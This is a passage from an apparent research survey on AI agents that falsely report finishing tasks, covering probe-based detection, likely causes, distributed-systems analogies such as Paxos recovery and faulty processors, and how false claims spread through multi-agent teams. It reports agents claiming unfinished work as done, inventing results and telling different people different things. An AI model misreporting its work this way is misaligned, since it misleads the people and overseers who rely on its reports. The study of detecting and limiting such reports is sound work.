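An agent that reports success despite an error message in its context may have noticed the failure and left it out, or may have overlooked it. To look for evidence inside the model, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, trained a probe to predict whether a run would end in a report that falsely implied success. A probe is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They avoided the word "deception" because nobody can infer intent from a record of actions.

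The data cover 3,210 runs with three small open models, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma3-12B. The impossible tasks came from Guo and colleagues, and GPT-5.5 wrote similar tasks that the agents could complete. The probe assigned a higher risk to a randomly chosen false report than to a randomly chosen accurate one 91% to 93% of the time. The best language-model judge that read the full run did so 81% to 84% of the time. Runs that ended in a false report also had higher risk scores before the agent wrote the report. The score climbed gradually in Gemma and Qwen3-14B and was high from early on in Qwen3-8B.

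This fits the idea that a model represents its own failure and then omits it, but does not establish that idea. The probe learned to distinguish runs that end in a false report from runs that end in an accurate one, whether of success or failure. It may therefore have picked up signs of a difficult task, or of a task on which models tend to guess. Consistent with this, the probe lost much of its accuracy without the internal state from the first step, which the model computes before it has called any tool. The possible and impossible tasks also came from different authors, so the probe may partly have learned to tell the two sets apart. A more direct test would train a probe only on whether the work is complete and then apply it to agents that falsely report success.

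Xu and colleagues also used the probe to intervene. When the risk score passed a threshold, the harness told the agent to review its history and check whether the evidence supported its claims. They compared this with three versions of the prompt:

| Model | Prompt | False reports without the review | False reports with the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | Urges the agent not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
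| Gemma3-12B | Neutral | 57.9% | 19.3% |
| Gemma3-12B | Asks for honesty about limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Urges the agent not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Neutral | 73.6% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | Asks for honesty about limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |

The review added no facts about the task, so in most of these runs the context already held enough information for an accurate report. Xu and colleagues did not test a review in every run for comparison, so it is unclear how much the probe itself contributed.

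### Missing signals or rewarded success

These results have two possible explanations. Agents may misreport mainly because nothing in their context clearly marks a failure. Or training may reward answers that look complete and helpful, so models learn to produce such answers even when they have failed. Guo and colleagues suggest that both contribute, but they test neither.

If missing signals were the main cause, agents would report accurately whenever a tool signalled its failure. They would also make mistakes in both directions, forgetting finished work as well as claiming unfinished work. Sethi and colleagues' zero rates of misreporting for signalled failures fit the first prediction. The agents that failed to stop after compaction fit the second. Their behavior is hard to explain by a habit of appearing successful, since agents with that habit would have declared the task finished.

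If the cause were training that rewards apparent success, agents would make false reports even after clear error messages, and those reports would mostly overstate what the agent had achieved. Asking for honesty would reduce them even if the facts stayed the same. Guo and colleagues' broken-tool tasks and Xu and colleagues' prompts fit this explanation better. In Xu and colleagues' tests, removing the line that urged agents not to give up made little difference, which suggests that the model tended towards finished-looking answers before it read the prompt.

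Even Sethi and colleagues' own remedy fits poorly with the missing-signal explanation. The line about retrieval status did not make the tool's response any clearer, yet the model then recognised nearly all the failures it had previously missed, so the information was already in its context. The prompt added a definition of failure, a reason to check and an acceptable way to report the result. Removing the fixed answer format in Guo and colleagues' tasks also gave agents a way to report failure, and it helped too.

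On this evidence, missing signals explain most of the errors that follow hidden tool failures, and lossy summaries explain most of the confusion about finished work. Neither explains why an agent would read an error message and then invent a dose. Training that rewards success is a more plausible cause of that behavior, but the evidence is indirect because none of these researchers changed how a model was trained and compared its reports before and after.

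An easier experiment would take Guo and colleagues' broken-tool tasks and change only how the tool reports the failure, from an ordinary sentence to an "error" status to a response that stops the run until the agent acknowledges it. If the 62.5% fell close to zero as the reports became harder to miss, engineers could fix most of the problem in the harness. If it stayed high, they would need better training or a check that doesn't rely on the agent's account.

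## Has distributed computing met machines that misremember what they did?

Engineers had to deal with lost records long before language models, because a computer that restarts after a crash loses whatever was only in its working memory. *The collective memory of amnesic processes* calls such machines amnesic and mentions two remedies, saving the information where it survives a crash or recovering it from other machines after the restart. Researchers have also studied machines that compute wrong results without any sign of error, which are the closest precedents for an agent that misreports its own past.

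### Saving a vote before sending it

Stable storage is storage that survives a crash, normally a disk. Course slides from the University of Washington describe the simplest way to use it. A node writes each message to disk before handling it, and after a restart it replays the saved messages. Because the node's program is deterministic, meaning that the same messages always lead to the same state, the replay restores the state from before the crash.

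The order in which a node saves and sends a vote matters. If it sends the vote and crashes before saving it, it restarts with no record of the vote and may send a different one, although another machine has already counted the first. If it saves the vote and crashes before sending it, the only effect on the other machines is a missing message, which their protocol has to tolerate anyway.

This kind of safety slows a system down. *Paxos Made Live* (Chandra, Griesemer and Redstone, 2007) describes a replicated database built at Google on Paxos, a protocol that lets a group of machines agree on a value even if some crash and some messages go missing. Basic Paxos needs five disk writes in sequence for each decision, one before each kind of message. An optimised version needs one write per machine.

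### How one lost record undoes a decision

In Paxos, proposers put forward values and acceptors vote on them. The group has chosen a value once a majority of acceptors has accepted it. Every attempt has a number and goes through two phases:

1. The proposer sends the acceptors a number higher than any it has seen. An acceptor that hasn't seen a higher one promises to reject lower-numbered attempts from then on. With the promise, it reports the latest value it has accepted, if any, and that value's number.
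2. When a majority has promised, the proposer sends a value for them to accept. If any promise reported an accepted value, the proposer must use the one with the highest number. Otherwise it can use its own.

The protocol works because any two majorities share at least one member, so once a majority has accepted a value, every later proposer must learn of it from at least one member.

Suppose acceptors A, B and C have to decide which of two agents handles the customer's $40 refund. Value X assigns the job to agent 1, and value Y to agent 2.

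1. Proposer P sends number 1 to A and B. Both promise, and both report that they have accepted nothing.
2. P asks A and B to accept X, and both do. Two of the three acceptors have now accepted X, so the group has chosen it. Agent 1 pays the customer.
3. B's disk fails, and B restarts with an empty record.
4. Proposer Q has heard nothing from P and sends number 2 to B and C. C has never accepted a value, and B has no record of accepting one, so both promise and report that they have accepted nothing.
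5. Q is free to propose Y. B and C accept it, so the group has chosen Y as well. Agent 2 pays the customer another 40 dollars.

The network delivered every message, and only one machine had a fault. If B had kept its record, it would have reported X in step 4, and Q would have had to propose X. B was the only acceptor in both majorities, so the guarantee depended on B's disk.

The evidence can also disappear. A later proposer that queries A and B will find X with number 1 and Y with number 2, and the rules require it to propose Y. Once A accepts Y, no acceptor has a current record that agent 1 ever had the job.

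B's answer in step 4 is a misreport in the sense used for agents, because B had accepted X but reported that it had accepted nothing. The protocol treats an empty record as proof that the acceptor accepted nothing, which is correct only if no acceptor loses its record.

### Rejoining without a vote

Chandra and colleagues' database supports Chubby, a service that other Google systems use for locks and small files. The database usually has five replicas, machines that each hold a full copy. Replicas occasionally lose data through hardware failures or operators' mistakes. Each file contains a checksum of its contents so that replicas can detect alterations. An empty disk is harder to interpret because a new replica also has one. Each new replica therefore leaves a marker in a separate file system. If a replica starts with an empty disk and finds its own marker, it has lost its data.

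Such a replica rejoins without a vote and copies the decisions it missed from the others. It makes no promises and accepts no values until it has observed one complete decision that began after its recovery started. According to Chandra and colleagues, this ensures that it cannot break an earlier promise.

That turned out to be wrong. *Diskless Paxos crash recovery*, a blog post by the programmer Edward Yang (ezyang, 2011), called the rule incorrect and left the reason "as an exercise for the reader". The problem comes from an optimisation in Chubby, which decides a long series of log entries and has a leader (an elected proposer) collect promises once for all later entries. A run with five replicas, R1 to R5, shows how the rule fails. R5 is the leader, with number 1.

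1. R1 tries to take over with number 2. R3 promises to reject lower numbers, but R1's request to R2 is slow to arrive.
2. R3 loses its disk, including the promise, and rejoins without a vote.
3. R2, R4 and R5 accept a value for entry 7. R3 observes this complete decision and starts voting again.
4. R1's request reaches R2, which promises. Together with its own promise and R3's, R1 now has a majority and becomes the leader.
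5. R5 hasn't heard about the change and proposes X for entry 8. R3, R4 and R5 accept, so the group has chosen X. R3 had promised R1 that it would refuse.
6. R1 proposes Y for entry 8. R1, R2 and R3 accept, so the group has chosen Y too.

In *Recovering Shared Objects Without Stable Storage*, Michael, Ports and colleagues (2017) examined three published recovery protocols, including Chubby's, and found that all could lose data. The protocols carefully restored the operations a replica had processed but did not reliably restore the promises it had made.

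In the comments on ezyang's post, Xiaodong Huang defended Chubby's rule. He argued that a replica is safe if it stays out of every decision that might have begun before its crash, and that the only difficulty is telling when a decision began. He is right if every log entry has its own round of promises, but in the run above, R3's promise covered entry 8 before anyone had proposed a value for it.

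ezyang's own alternative, which used clocks in place of disks, had a flaw as well. Huang described a run with three nodes in which one node lost its memory and the group chose two values. ezyang replied that the method is safe only if a majority continues to hold a value once the group has chosen it. Huang objected that a real system has no easy way to ensure this.

### Recovering from the other machines

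Michael and colleagues' solution works without any disk. It addresses a situation they call an unstable quorum, in which a majority has acknowledged a value but no longer holds it:

1. A writer sends X to A, B and C. B stores X in memory and acknowledges it.
2. B crashes and loses X. It restarts and rebuilds its state by querying A and C, but X hasn't reached either of them yet.
3. X reaches A, which acknowledges it.

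The writer now has two acknowledgements out of three, but only A holds X.

To prevent this, a node gets a new incarnation number at every restart. Each node keeps a list, called a crash vector, of the latest incarnation number it has seen for every other node, and attaches the list to its messages. When B recovers, it gives A and C its new number. A's acknowledgement therefore arrives with B's new number, while B's acknowledgement has the old one. The writer detects the mismatch, discards B's acknowledgement and sends X to B again.

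In the refund example, B could not have voted again until both A and C had replied, and A would have given it X. If A had been down, B would have had to wait. Michael and colleagues prove that the method never loses a completed write, but it makes progress only while a majority of nodes stays in service long enough. They also assume that a restarting process knows it is restarting, since that knowledge triggers the recovery procedure.

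### Three possible answers

A record can also be damaged rather than lost. Alagappan, Ganesan and colleagues (2018) show in *Protocol-Aware Recovery for Consensus-Based Storage* that a system can detect the damage and still be unsafe. They tested ZooKeeper and LogCabin, two replicated storage systems that sometimes respond to a corrupted log entry by deleting it and everything after it.

In their example, servers S1, S2 and S3 hold committed entries 1, 2 and 3, while S4 and S5 have fallen behind and hold none. S1 finds that its copy of entry 1 is corrupted and deletes its copies of all three entries. S2 and S3 then crash. S1, S4 and S5 form a majority, elect S1 as leader and write new entries in the same places. When S2 and S3 come back, they copy S1's log, so entries 1 to 3 are gone from every server even though S1's checksum correctly detected the corruption.

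Alagappan and colleagues designed a method called CTRL to avoid this. It first separates writes interrupted by a crash from data corrupted later. A server stores a small extra record with each log entry. If an entry is unreadable and its record is missing, the server must have crashed while writing. The server can delete that entry because it had not yet acknowledged it to anyone. If the record is there, the entry was probably complete, and the server must keep its place in the log. The evidence can be ambiguous for the last entry in a log, in which case CTRL treats the entry as corrupted.

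When the leader has a corrupted entry, it queries the other servers, which can give three answers:

- "have": the server has a good copy, and the leader uses it for the repair.
- "dontHave": the server never received the entry. If a majority gives this answer, the group cannot have committed the entry, so the leader deletes it.
- "haveFaulty": the server received the entry but its copy is corrupted as well. The leader waits for other answers.

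Without the third answer, a server with a corrupted copy would have to answer "dontHave", and the leader might count that answer towards the majority needed to delete committed data. If every copy is corrupted, CTRL waits indefinitely.

Each server also keeps information about itself, such as the current epoch (the numbered period of one leader's term). Repairing this with another server's copy could break the protocol, so CTRL stores two copies locally. Agents have a worse version of this problem, because a refund agent's peers have no copy of what it did unless the harness gives them one.

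### Processors that compute the wrong answer

All of these recovery methods assume that a machine computes correctly with whatever data it has. Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) report in *Cores that don't count* that some processors at Google did not. A modern processor has many cores that each execute instructions, and a few of the cores at Google had manufacturing defects that made them return wrong results for particular instructions. The paper calls such cores "mercurial".

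The blog post *Unreliability At Scale* (2021) quotes much of this paper and of a similar one from Facebook. Google noticed the problem when a data-analysis system began to give wrong answers after a correct change to a software library made heavier use of previously rarely used instructions. Google found a few mercurial cores per several thousand machines and spent many engineer-decades on the problem.

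A program at Facebook computed each file's size before decompressing it. On core 59 of one processor, 1.1 to the power of 53, rounded down to a whole number, came out as 0 instead of 156. The same core correctly gave 142 for 1.1 to the power of 52. When the computed size was 0, the program did not write the file, so files went missing from the database and the application that needed them failed. The machine's logs showed no errors. Engineers reduced the code that reproduced the error from 430,000 lines to 60 lines of machine instructions.

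This is closer to a false success than anything in the recovery literature is. The wrong value arrived on time and in the right format, and the components that received it worked as designed. One of Google's cases also shows why a faulty component can't reliably check its own work. A core encrypted data incorrectly but made a matching error when decrypting, so a test on that core returned the original text. Decrypting the data on any other core produced gibberish.

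The obvious remedy is to repeat the computation on a different core. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system, Orthrus, that does this in the background for operations that programmers mark as important. With one core doing the checking, it detected 87% of the errors the researchers injected, and with four cores it detected 96%. Comparing results works because a healthy core always gives the same answer to the same calculation. But two agents that summarize the same log will use different words even if both are right, so a difference between their summaries doesn't show that either made a mistake.

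### Between crashing and lying

A crash model doesn't cover these faults, but defending against Byzantine faults adds substantial overhead. Alagappan and colleagues put the throughput of a Byzantine-tolerant system at half that of a crash-tolerant one. Several researchers have therefore defined fault models between the two.

Thambidurai and Park (1988) classified faults by what the other machines observe. Every correct machine can detect a benign fault. In a symmetric fault, the faulty machine sends the same wrong value to everyone. In an asymmetric fault, the hardest kind to tolerate, it equivocates, sending different values to different machines. Their algorithm was meant to tolerate more of the milder faults than one that treats every fault as Byzantine. Lincoln and Rushby (1993) tried to verify it by machine, found a flaw despite its published proof, and corrected it in *A Formally Verified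 Algorithm for Interactive Consistency Under a Hybrid Fault Model*.

A refund agent that sends the same false "refunded" to the whole team has a symmetric fault. The agent Ash, which told one person that a record was gone and told another that it still knew him, had an asymmetric one. The classification is useful for agents because no one has to decide whether the agent was lying. But it describes only one exchange of messages. An agent with a wrong summary may give everyone the same answer today and a different one after its next compaction.

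Correia, Gómez Ferro and colleagues (2012), in *Practical Hardening of Crash-Tolerant Systems*, proposed the arbitrary state corruption model. It assumes that a process's entire state, including the marker of which instruction comes next, can change into any other state, but without malicious intent. Each process checks itself for corruption and, if it finds any, stops or stays silent instead of sending wrong messages. Designers can then use a protocol that handles only crashes and lost messages. Correia and colleagues measured up to 70% more throughput with this approach than with a Byzantine-tolerant version.

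It would also be very useful for agents to give no answer instead of a wrong one, because an orchestrator can handle silence with a timer and a lookup. But the method relies on corruption causing a detectable mismatch within the process. If a compaction summary wrongly contains the line "customer refunded", the agent's context may contain nothing that conflicts with it.

The restart-rollback model that Dinis describes comes closer. It deals with trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that store their long-term data outside. After a restart, one may load an old version of its data. A checksum accepts the old version because it is intact and was once correct. Chandra and colleagues mention the same problem in a footnote, but they judge it unlikely and do not handle it directly. Dinis adapted Paxos to this model and measured between 1.25 and 55 times the throughput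 of Byzantine-tolerant protocols.

An agent that the harness restores from a checkpoint is in the same position because its context is intact and correct but out of date. This is the only form of agent misreport that existing theory describes well, and designers could handle it with the same methods if other machines hold newer records.

### What a process can know

Halpern and Moses (1990) observe that a processor's actions can depend only on its local information, so they define its knowledge in terms of that information. A processor's local history consists of its starting state and the messages it has sent and received. In the most detailed version of the definition, a processor knows a fact if the fact is true in every situation, in any run the protocol allows, where the processor has the same local history. In the two generals puzzle, the general who sends the last message has the same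 history whether or not the messenger arrives, and so doesn't know whether the other general received the message.

Under this definition, a processor can't know anything false, because the real situation is always one of those it has to consider. Suppose the payment service sends a confirmation only after the money has moved. If the refund agent has received a confirmation, the money has moved in every run that gives the agent this history, so the agent knows that the customer has her refund.

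Now suppose the call returned an error and a faulty summary replaced it with "customer refunded". The agent then acts on text that isn't its history, a case the definition doesn't cover because it takes the history to be what really happened. One way around this is to treat the agent's current context as its local state. The same context could then arise after a successful refund and after a failed one, so the agent doesn't know whether the refund went through. That conclusion is correct, but it leaves out that the agent reports the refund as a fact.

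The same reasoning applies to B in the Paxos example. Once disks can fail, B's record could be empty because it accepted nothing or because it accepted X and the record was lost. B gave a false answer only because its protocol was written for a system in which records never disappear. Chubby's marker, Michael and colleagues' recovery procedure and CTRL's "haveFaulty" answer all let a machine respond differently when nothing happened and when it has no reliable record of what happened.

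### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Faulty machines and misreporting agents differ in several ways that matter to a designer:

| | Machine with a lost or corrupted record | Agent that misreports its actions |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Rare for any one machine | About 12% of completion reports in the simulated shop |
| Detection | Often a checksum, an empty disk or a marker | No check on the text itself can show that it is false |
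| What is left | Usually a gap or unreadable data | A complete and plausible account |
| Start of recovery | A restart or a failed check | Often nothing, because the agent keeps working |
| Source for repair | Copies on other machines | The environment or the harness log, if anyone can read them |

The frequencies have different units. A few mercurial cores per several thousand machines is a share of hardware, while 12% is a share of messages, calculated from Advani's counts for one benchmark. A single bad core can corrupt many results before anyone finds it. Still, engineers can treat machine amnesia as an exception and accept a slow recovery each time. A team that ran a full recovery after every doubtful completion report would spend most of its time on recovery.

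The contrast between a gap and a plausible account also has exceptions on both sides. A mercurial core produces a wrong number and a rolled-back disk holds an old file, and neither looks like a gap. An agent sometimes does leave a gap, such as when it forgets that it finished a step and repeats it.

An agent that fills the gap with an invention can do more damage than B did with its empty record. If B had reported accepting Z under number 1, although nobody had ever proposed Z, Q would have had to propose Z instead of its own value, and B and C would have accepted it. The empty record allowed a second proposal to compete with the first, but here a correctly working proposer spreads the invented value. Paxos has no defence against this because its rules treat an acceptor's report as evidence. Few people would use a language model as a Paxos acceptor, but an orchestrator that asks an agent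 what the team decided earlier gives the answer much the same authority.

Stable storage doesn't solve the problem either, because it preserves whatever the node writes. If an agent saves its own summary to a file, any false entry in it will survive a crash. Replaying a log is also harder, since a model may choose different actions when it receives the same messages again. A harness would have to replay the recorded outputs and tool results instead of running the model again, which requires a record that the model didn't write.

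CTRL's third answer, "haveFaulty", transfers most easily to agents. Agents usually report either that a task is done or that it isn't, and neither is accurate when a payment call timed out or the context contains only a summary of it. Sethi and colleagues' OK-or-FAILED line gave their model a way to report a failed lookup. A refund agent could have a status for "attempted, outcome unknown", which would tell the orchestrator to query the payment service. An agent that wrongly believes it has seen a confirmation would not use that status, just as a server whose corrupted data passed its checksum would never answer "haveFaulty".

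## How does a false report spread through a team?

A false report spreads through agents that are working correctly. In the refund example, an agent falsely reports "refunded" in a message. The orchestrator relies on that message when it instructs the mail agent, which then emails the customer. These actions also leave records that seem to confirm the false claim. If a bookkeeping agent also closes the order, the shop has a task list with the refund marked as done, a sent confirmation and a closed order.

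A week later the customer asks where her money is, and a support agent searches the shop's records. The task list, the email and the closed order all indicate that she has been refunded. But all three are based on the refund agent's message, so together they are no better evidence than the message alone. The support agent can't tell this unless the records include their provenance, or where each statement came from. Only the payment service has independent information, and it has no record of a transfer.

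A false report is much easier to correct before an agent acts on it. An orchestrator can delete a false entry from its task list, but it can't unsend an email that an agent sent because of that entry.

*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh et al., 2026) describes a test task with the same structure, in which an agent books a flight through a web browser and then adds the confirmed flight to a shared calendar. The study, by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, tested a single agent with a simulated user for leaks of personal data. Across its 12 tasks, reviewers also noticed mismatches between what agents claimed and what they did. If an agent in the flight task wrongly concluded that the booking had gone through, it would create a real calendar entry for a flight that nobody had booked. A colleague who opened the calendar, or another agent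 that planned a hotel stay around the flight, would take the entry as confirmation.

### What 95 failed runs show

Wang and colleagues also traced how errors led to the final failure in the 95 failed runs they sorted by MAST mode. For each run, they recorded where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When, a collection of failed attempts at question-answering tasks, and seven came from MAD.

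Claude labelled the runs, with a separate instance reading each one in full and filling in 38 fields according to a written protocol. There are no figures for its agreement with human readers, but the human labels in Who&When offer a partial check, because they mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Claude's starting point matched that step in 40 of the 88 runs, came earlier in 37 and later in 11. The earlier starting points are compatible with the human labels, since a wrong assumption can be in a plan for some time before an agent acts on it. The researchers examined the 11 later cases by hand and found that in most of them, the agents had repaired the error the human had marked and a different error had caused the failure.

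In the Who&When runs, errors started early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The visible failure came a median of 5.5 steps later, or 67% of the run's length, and the longest gap was 126 steps. In between, agents typically reused the wrong information about five times. Usually, as in the first stages of the refund example, an agent forms a wrong belief about the task and sends it to another agent, and an agent then acts on it. In ten runs the error entered even earlier, when a manager gave its group of experts a garbled or different task, so they worked on a question the user hadn't asked.

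Most of the runs contained evidence that could have exposed the error:

| Evidence against the error, before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| None | 27 |
| An agent had it in its input and never mentioned it | 41 |
| An agent acknowledged it and carried on unchanged | 19 |
| An agent acted on it | 7 |
| It was in the record, but no agent saw it | 1 |

Of the 95 runs, 68 (72%) contained contrary evidence, and in 60 of those 68 (88%) an agent had the evidence but did not act on it. In 32 runs, the evidence was already there when the error began.

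In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged that something was wrong. Only three of those warnings came from an agent that was neither the one that made the error nor its orchestrator. In another 14 runs, an agent only expressed uncertainty, for example by writing "please verify", and no agent followed up. The team responded in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the wrong information, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the team returned to the same loop.

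These figures cover only failed runs, which makes teams look worse at correcting themselves than they are. If an agent notices contrary evidence, fixes the error and finishes the task, the run isn't in the sample. Such corrections do happen, since agents repaired errors in most of the 11 disputed runs. The 88% is therefore the share of evidence that went unused in failed runs, not the chance that an agent will ignore evidence.

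The 95 failures are also limited as evidence about false reports because only about a quarter began with a fabrication, while 40 began with a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. The runs took place in sandboxes and none changed a shared or outside system, so they document how a false belief gets into a message and then into a plan, but not how it leads to an email, a payment or a calendar entry. The run with the renamed "Alex Turner" account did change such a system, but it came from a different collection.

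### Which controls would have reached the error

For each run, Claude also listed the kinds of control that would have detected the error and been able to act on it, and picked the most direct one:

| Control | Runs it would have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence | 70 | 11 |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits | 64 | 17 |
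| Rechecking beliefs against the environment | 41 | 17 |
| A rule for ending stalled runs | 38 | 14 |
| Provenance on stored facts | 36 | 20 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | 1 | 0 |

A provenance rule against storing any claim without a source was most often the most direct control, because it would have rejected most of the fabrications. An independent judge could have helped in the most runs, because so many contained unused evidence.

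A checkpoint does not detect anything, which probably explains its low count. Wang and colleagues separately found that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so a restored agent would have repeated the error.

The researchers based all of these judgements on written records and did not rerun any agent with a control in place. The counts for the judge are probably optimistic because they rest on the assumption that a judge would recognise the evidence. In 41 runs, an agent had the same evidence in its input and never mentioned it.

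### How an adopted claim multiplies

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model a false claim in a team much as epidemiologists model an infection. They draw the team as a graph, with an arrow from each agent to every agent that reads its output. An agent has adopted the claim if its output asserts the claim or depends on it. If *s*ᵢ(*t*) is the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*, then

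*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *δ*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − *β* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product covers every agent *j* whose output *i* reads. The first term covers an agent that already had the claim and keeps it, and *δ* is the chance that it drops the claim in a given round. The second covers an agent that didn't have the claim and picks it up from at least one colleague, each of whom passes it on with probability *β*.

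The product means that an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when more colleagues repeat it. For a team in which agents read one another's messages freely, Xie and colleagues estimated *β* at 0.37. An agent therefore has a 37% chance of adopting a claim after reading one colleague who has adopted it, and a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³) after reading three. The formula counts three separate attempts even if all three colleagues got the claim from the same message, as with the support agent's three agreeing records.

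The model also predicts that a claim few agents have adopted will spread if *βρ* > *δ*. Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the graph, which measures how strongly the connections feed back into one another. In a team of five where everyone reads everyone else, *ρ* is 4, so *βρ* is about 1.5. The estimated *δ* for that kind of team is 0.025, so the claim should spread quickly.

The condition predicts spread poorly in a pipeline. In a strictly one-way chain, no output returns to an earlier agent, so *ρ* is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, but a false claim can still pass from the first agent to the last. Adoption reached 92% in the chain layout that Xie and colleagues measured. They describe the condition as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

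They tested the model on four team layouts by planting a claim, recording how many agents had adopted it after each round, and fitting *β* and *δ* to each curve. The formula fits these teams closely, but with two adjustable numbers for each curve, that doesn't show it could forecast how a new team would behave. The values of *δ* are more informative. They were between 0 and 0.025 in every layout, so agents almost never dropped the claim once they had adopted it.

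In a related experiment, the researchers planted an outdated but plausible notice about a data source that had moved. In five of six popular frameworks, every agent eventually adopted it, even where the team included a reviewer. The notice was part of the first agent's system instructions, which models learn to follow, so it had an advantage over an ordinary report. When the researchers inserted a bare false claim through ordinary messages, it rarely reached the final product. The clear exception was one set of maths and logic problems in MetaGPT, where it did so 46.7% of the time. Wording that made the claim sound authoritative raised the share to 85% or more in most settings. An agent's report on its own completed work probably spreads at a rate between these extremes, since it arrives as an ordinary message but comes from the agent that should know what it did.

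### When errors fade instead

Jamshidi, Dakhel and colleagues (2026) found the opposite pattern in *Hallucination Cascade*, a study in which two or three agents in sequence wrote and revised answers on ten subjects, such as photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into claims and scored the claims from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning weaker support. In the 250 chains with three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last.

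Between one agent and the next, about 35% of the tracked claims were corrected, another 19% became less wrong, about 21% kept their errors, and only 7% became worse. Later agents also deleted claims or "corrected" true ones, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 even though the share of unsupported material also fell.

The main comparison has a serious flaw. The average scores for each model match the averages for each position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always wrote first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA-3-70B third. The decline could therefore mean only that LLaMA writes more cautiously than GPT-5.3. A comparison of different orders suggests that at least part of the decline is real, because chains that ended with GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33, lower than the 0.42 it scored when writing first. Jamshidi and colleagues announce chains with deliberately inserted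 errors but report no results for them.

Even if the decline is real, it may not carry over to false reports. A model can use what it learned in training to correct a wrong statement about photosynthesis, but not to determine whether a particular customer received her 40 dollars. A later agent can correct a false "refunded" only if it has access to the payment service or the harness log. Likewise, the agents in Xie and colleagues' experiment could not correct the outdated notice from general knowledge, because that knowledge didn't include where the team kept its data. This difference in what the receiver can know may account for much of the disagreement between the two studies.

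### Predicting the effect from each agent's habits

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, take a more detailed approach. They measure how each agent responds to an error in its input and use these measurements to predict the effect on the whole team:

1. They run the same task twice, once normally and once with a planted error.
2. A separate language model compares the two runs. It scores from 0 to 1 how much each agent's input and output changed, with separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, departures from the sources and irrelevance.
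3. From many such pairs, they estimate two sets of weights for each agent. One describes how changes in the incoming messages combine into a change in the agent's input, and the other how that change affects its output.
4. For a new planted error, they multiply the weights along each path to the final answer and add up the paths.

As a simplified example with one score instead of four, suppose a research agent passes on 80% of any change in its input and a writing agent passes on 50%. A change of 0.6 in the research agent's input should then change the final answer by 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.24. If a reviewer's notes also carry the error to the writing agent, that path adds to the total.

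The main test used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, with three Qwen models and six ways of organising a team. Yu and colleagues compared the predicted and measured strength of the effect in each setting. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order, averaged 0.84 across the three models. A regression that predicted the final change directly from the planted error, without accounting for the agents in between, averaged 0.47.

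The method is much better at ranking teams than at predicting how far an error will change the answer. Its predictions of the change were off by about 0.23 on average, on a scale of 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for the regression. In a broader test on ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Yu and colleagues also checked their scoring against two stronger models, but they note that this check does not validate the earlier scores used for the main correlations. An answer can also change a good deal and still be right, so a large change doesn't necessarily mean the task failed.

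To use the method for false reports, a team would have to plant some and measure how each agent responds. The weights for factual errors in Wikipedia questions may be a poor guide to how an orchestrator treats a false report of "refunded".

### Where the error enters the team

The effect of an error depends heavily on how many agents receive it directly. When Yu and colleagues gave every agent that read the shared task description the same factual error, average accuracy across the six team structures fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When only one agent received it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without errors but still lost 21 to 33 points when all the agents received the error.

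The team's structure also affected how much accuracy it lost. In the paper's example, a team that worked in feedback rounds had the smallest drop, from 34% to 28% correct, while a fully connected team using the same model fell from 38% to 8%. A false entry on a shared task list resembles the error that every agent reads, and a false message to one agent resembles the error that only one agent receives. In a team with an orchestrator, though, that one agent is the orchestrator, which instructs all the others.

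Xie and colleagues planted a false claim in two frameworks where a central agent manages several workers. When the claim started with the central agent, it infected the whole team in both frameworks. When it started with a worker, the infection rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph. The claim spreads through the team only if the central agent adopts it.

False reports usually come from workers. An orchestrator is probably more likely to pass on a worker's report that it has finished its task than the planted notice about a moved data source. The orchestrator may reasonably leave such a notice out of its next instruction, but it asked for the completion report and needs it before it can go on. The experiment can't show how large the difference is.

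Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put mistakes into some agents' responses, using six existing systems and four kinds of task. Hierarchical teams, in which one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, lost 5.5% of their performance. The other two structures, which had no director, lost 10.5% and 23.7%. These figures fit the idea that a central agent limits the damage from a faulty worker, but they don't cover cases where the central agent itself has accepted a false claim.

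If all messages pass through an orchestrator, the team has one place to stop a false report, but a message lost there stops the work, as happened in Zhou and colleagues' hierarchical teams.

The studies differ in the errors they used, and none of the experiments with planted errors used an agent's false account of its own action:

| Study | Error | Where it entered |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Whatever went wrong naturally, including some fabricated checks and results | Anywhere in the run |
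| Yu and colleagues | Planted factual errors, hallucinations, departures from sources and irrelevant content | The shared input, or one agent's input |
| Xie and colleagues | A planted outdated notice | The instructions of one agent |
| Jamshidi and colleagues | Unsupported claims that the models wrote unprompted | The text passed along a chain |
| Huang and colleagues | Planted mistakes in the agents' work | The responses of faulty agents |

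Huang and colleagues' faulty agents come closest to agents that misreport their own actions, since the errors are in what the agents produce. But another agent can find a mistake in code by reading or running it, whereas a false report of "refunded" comes with nothing to inspect.

### How false reports add up

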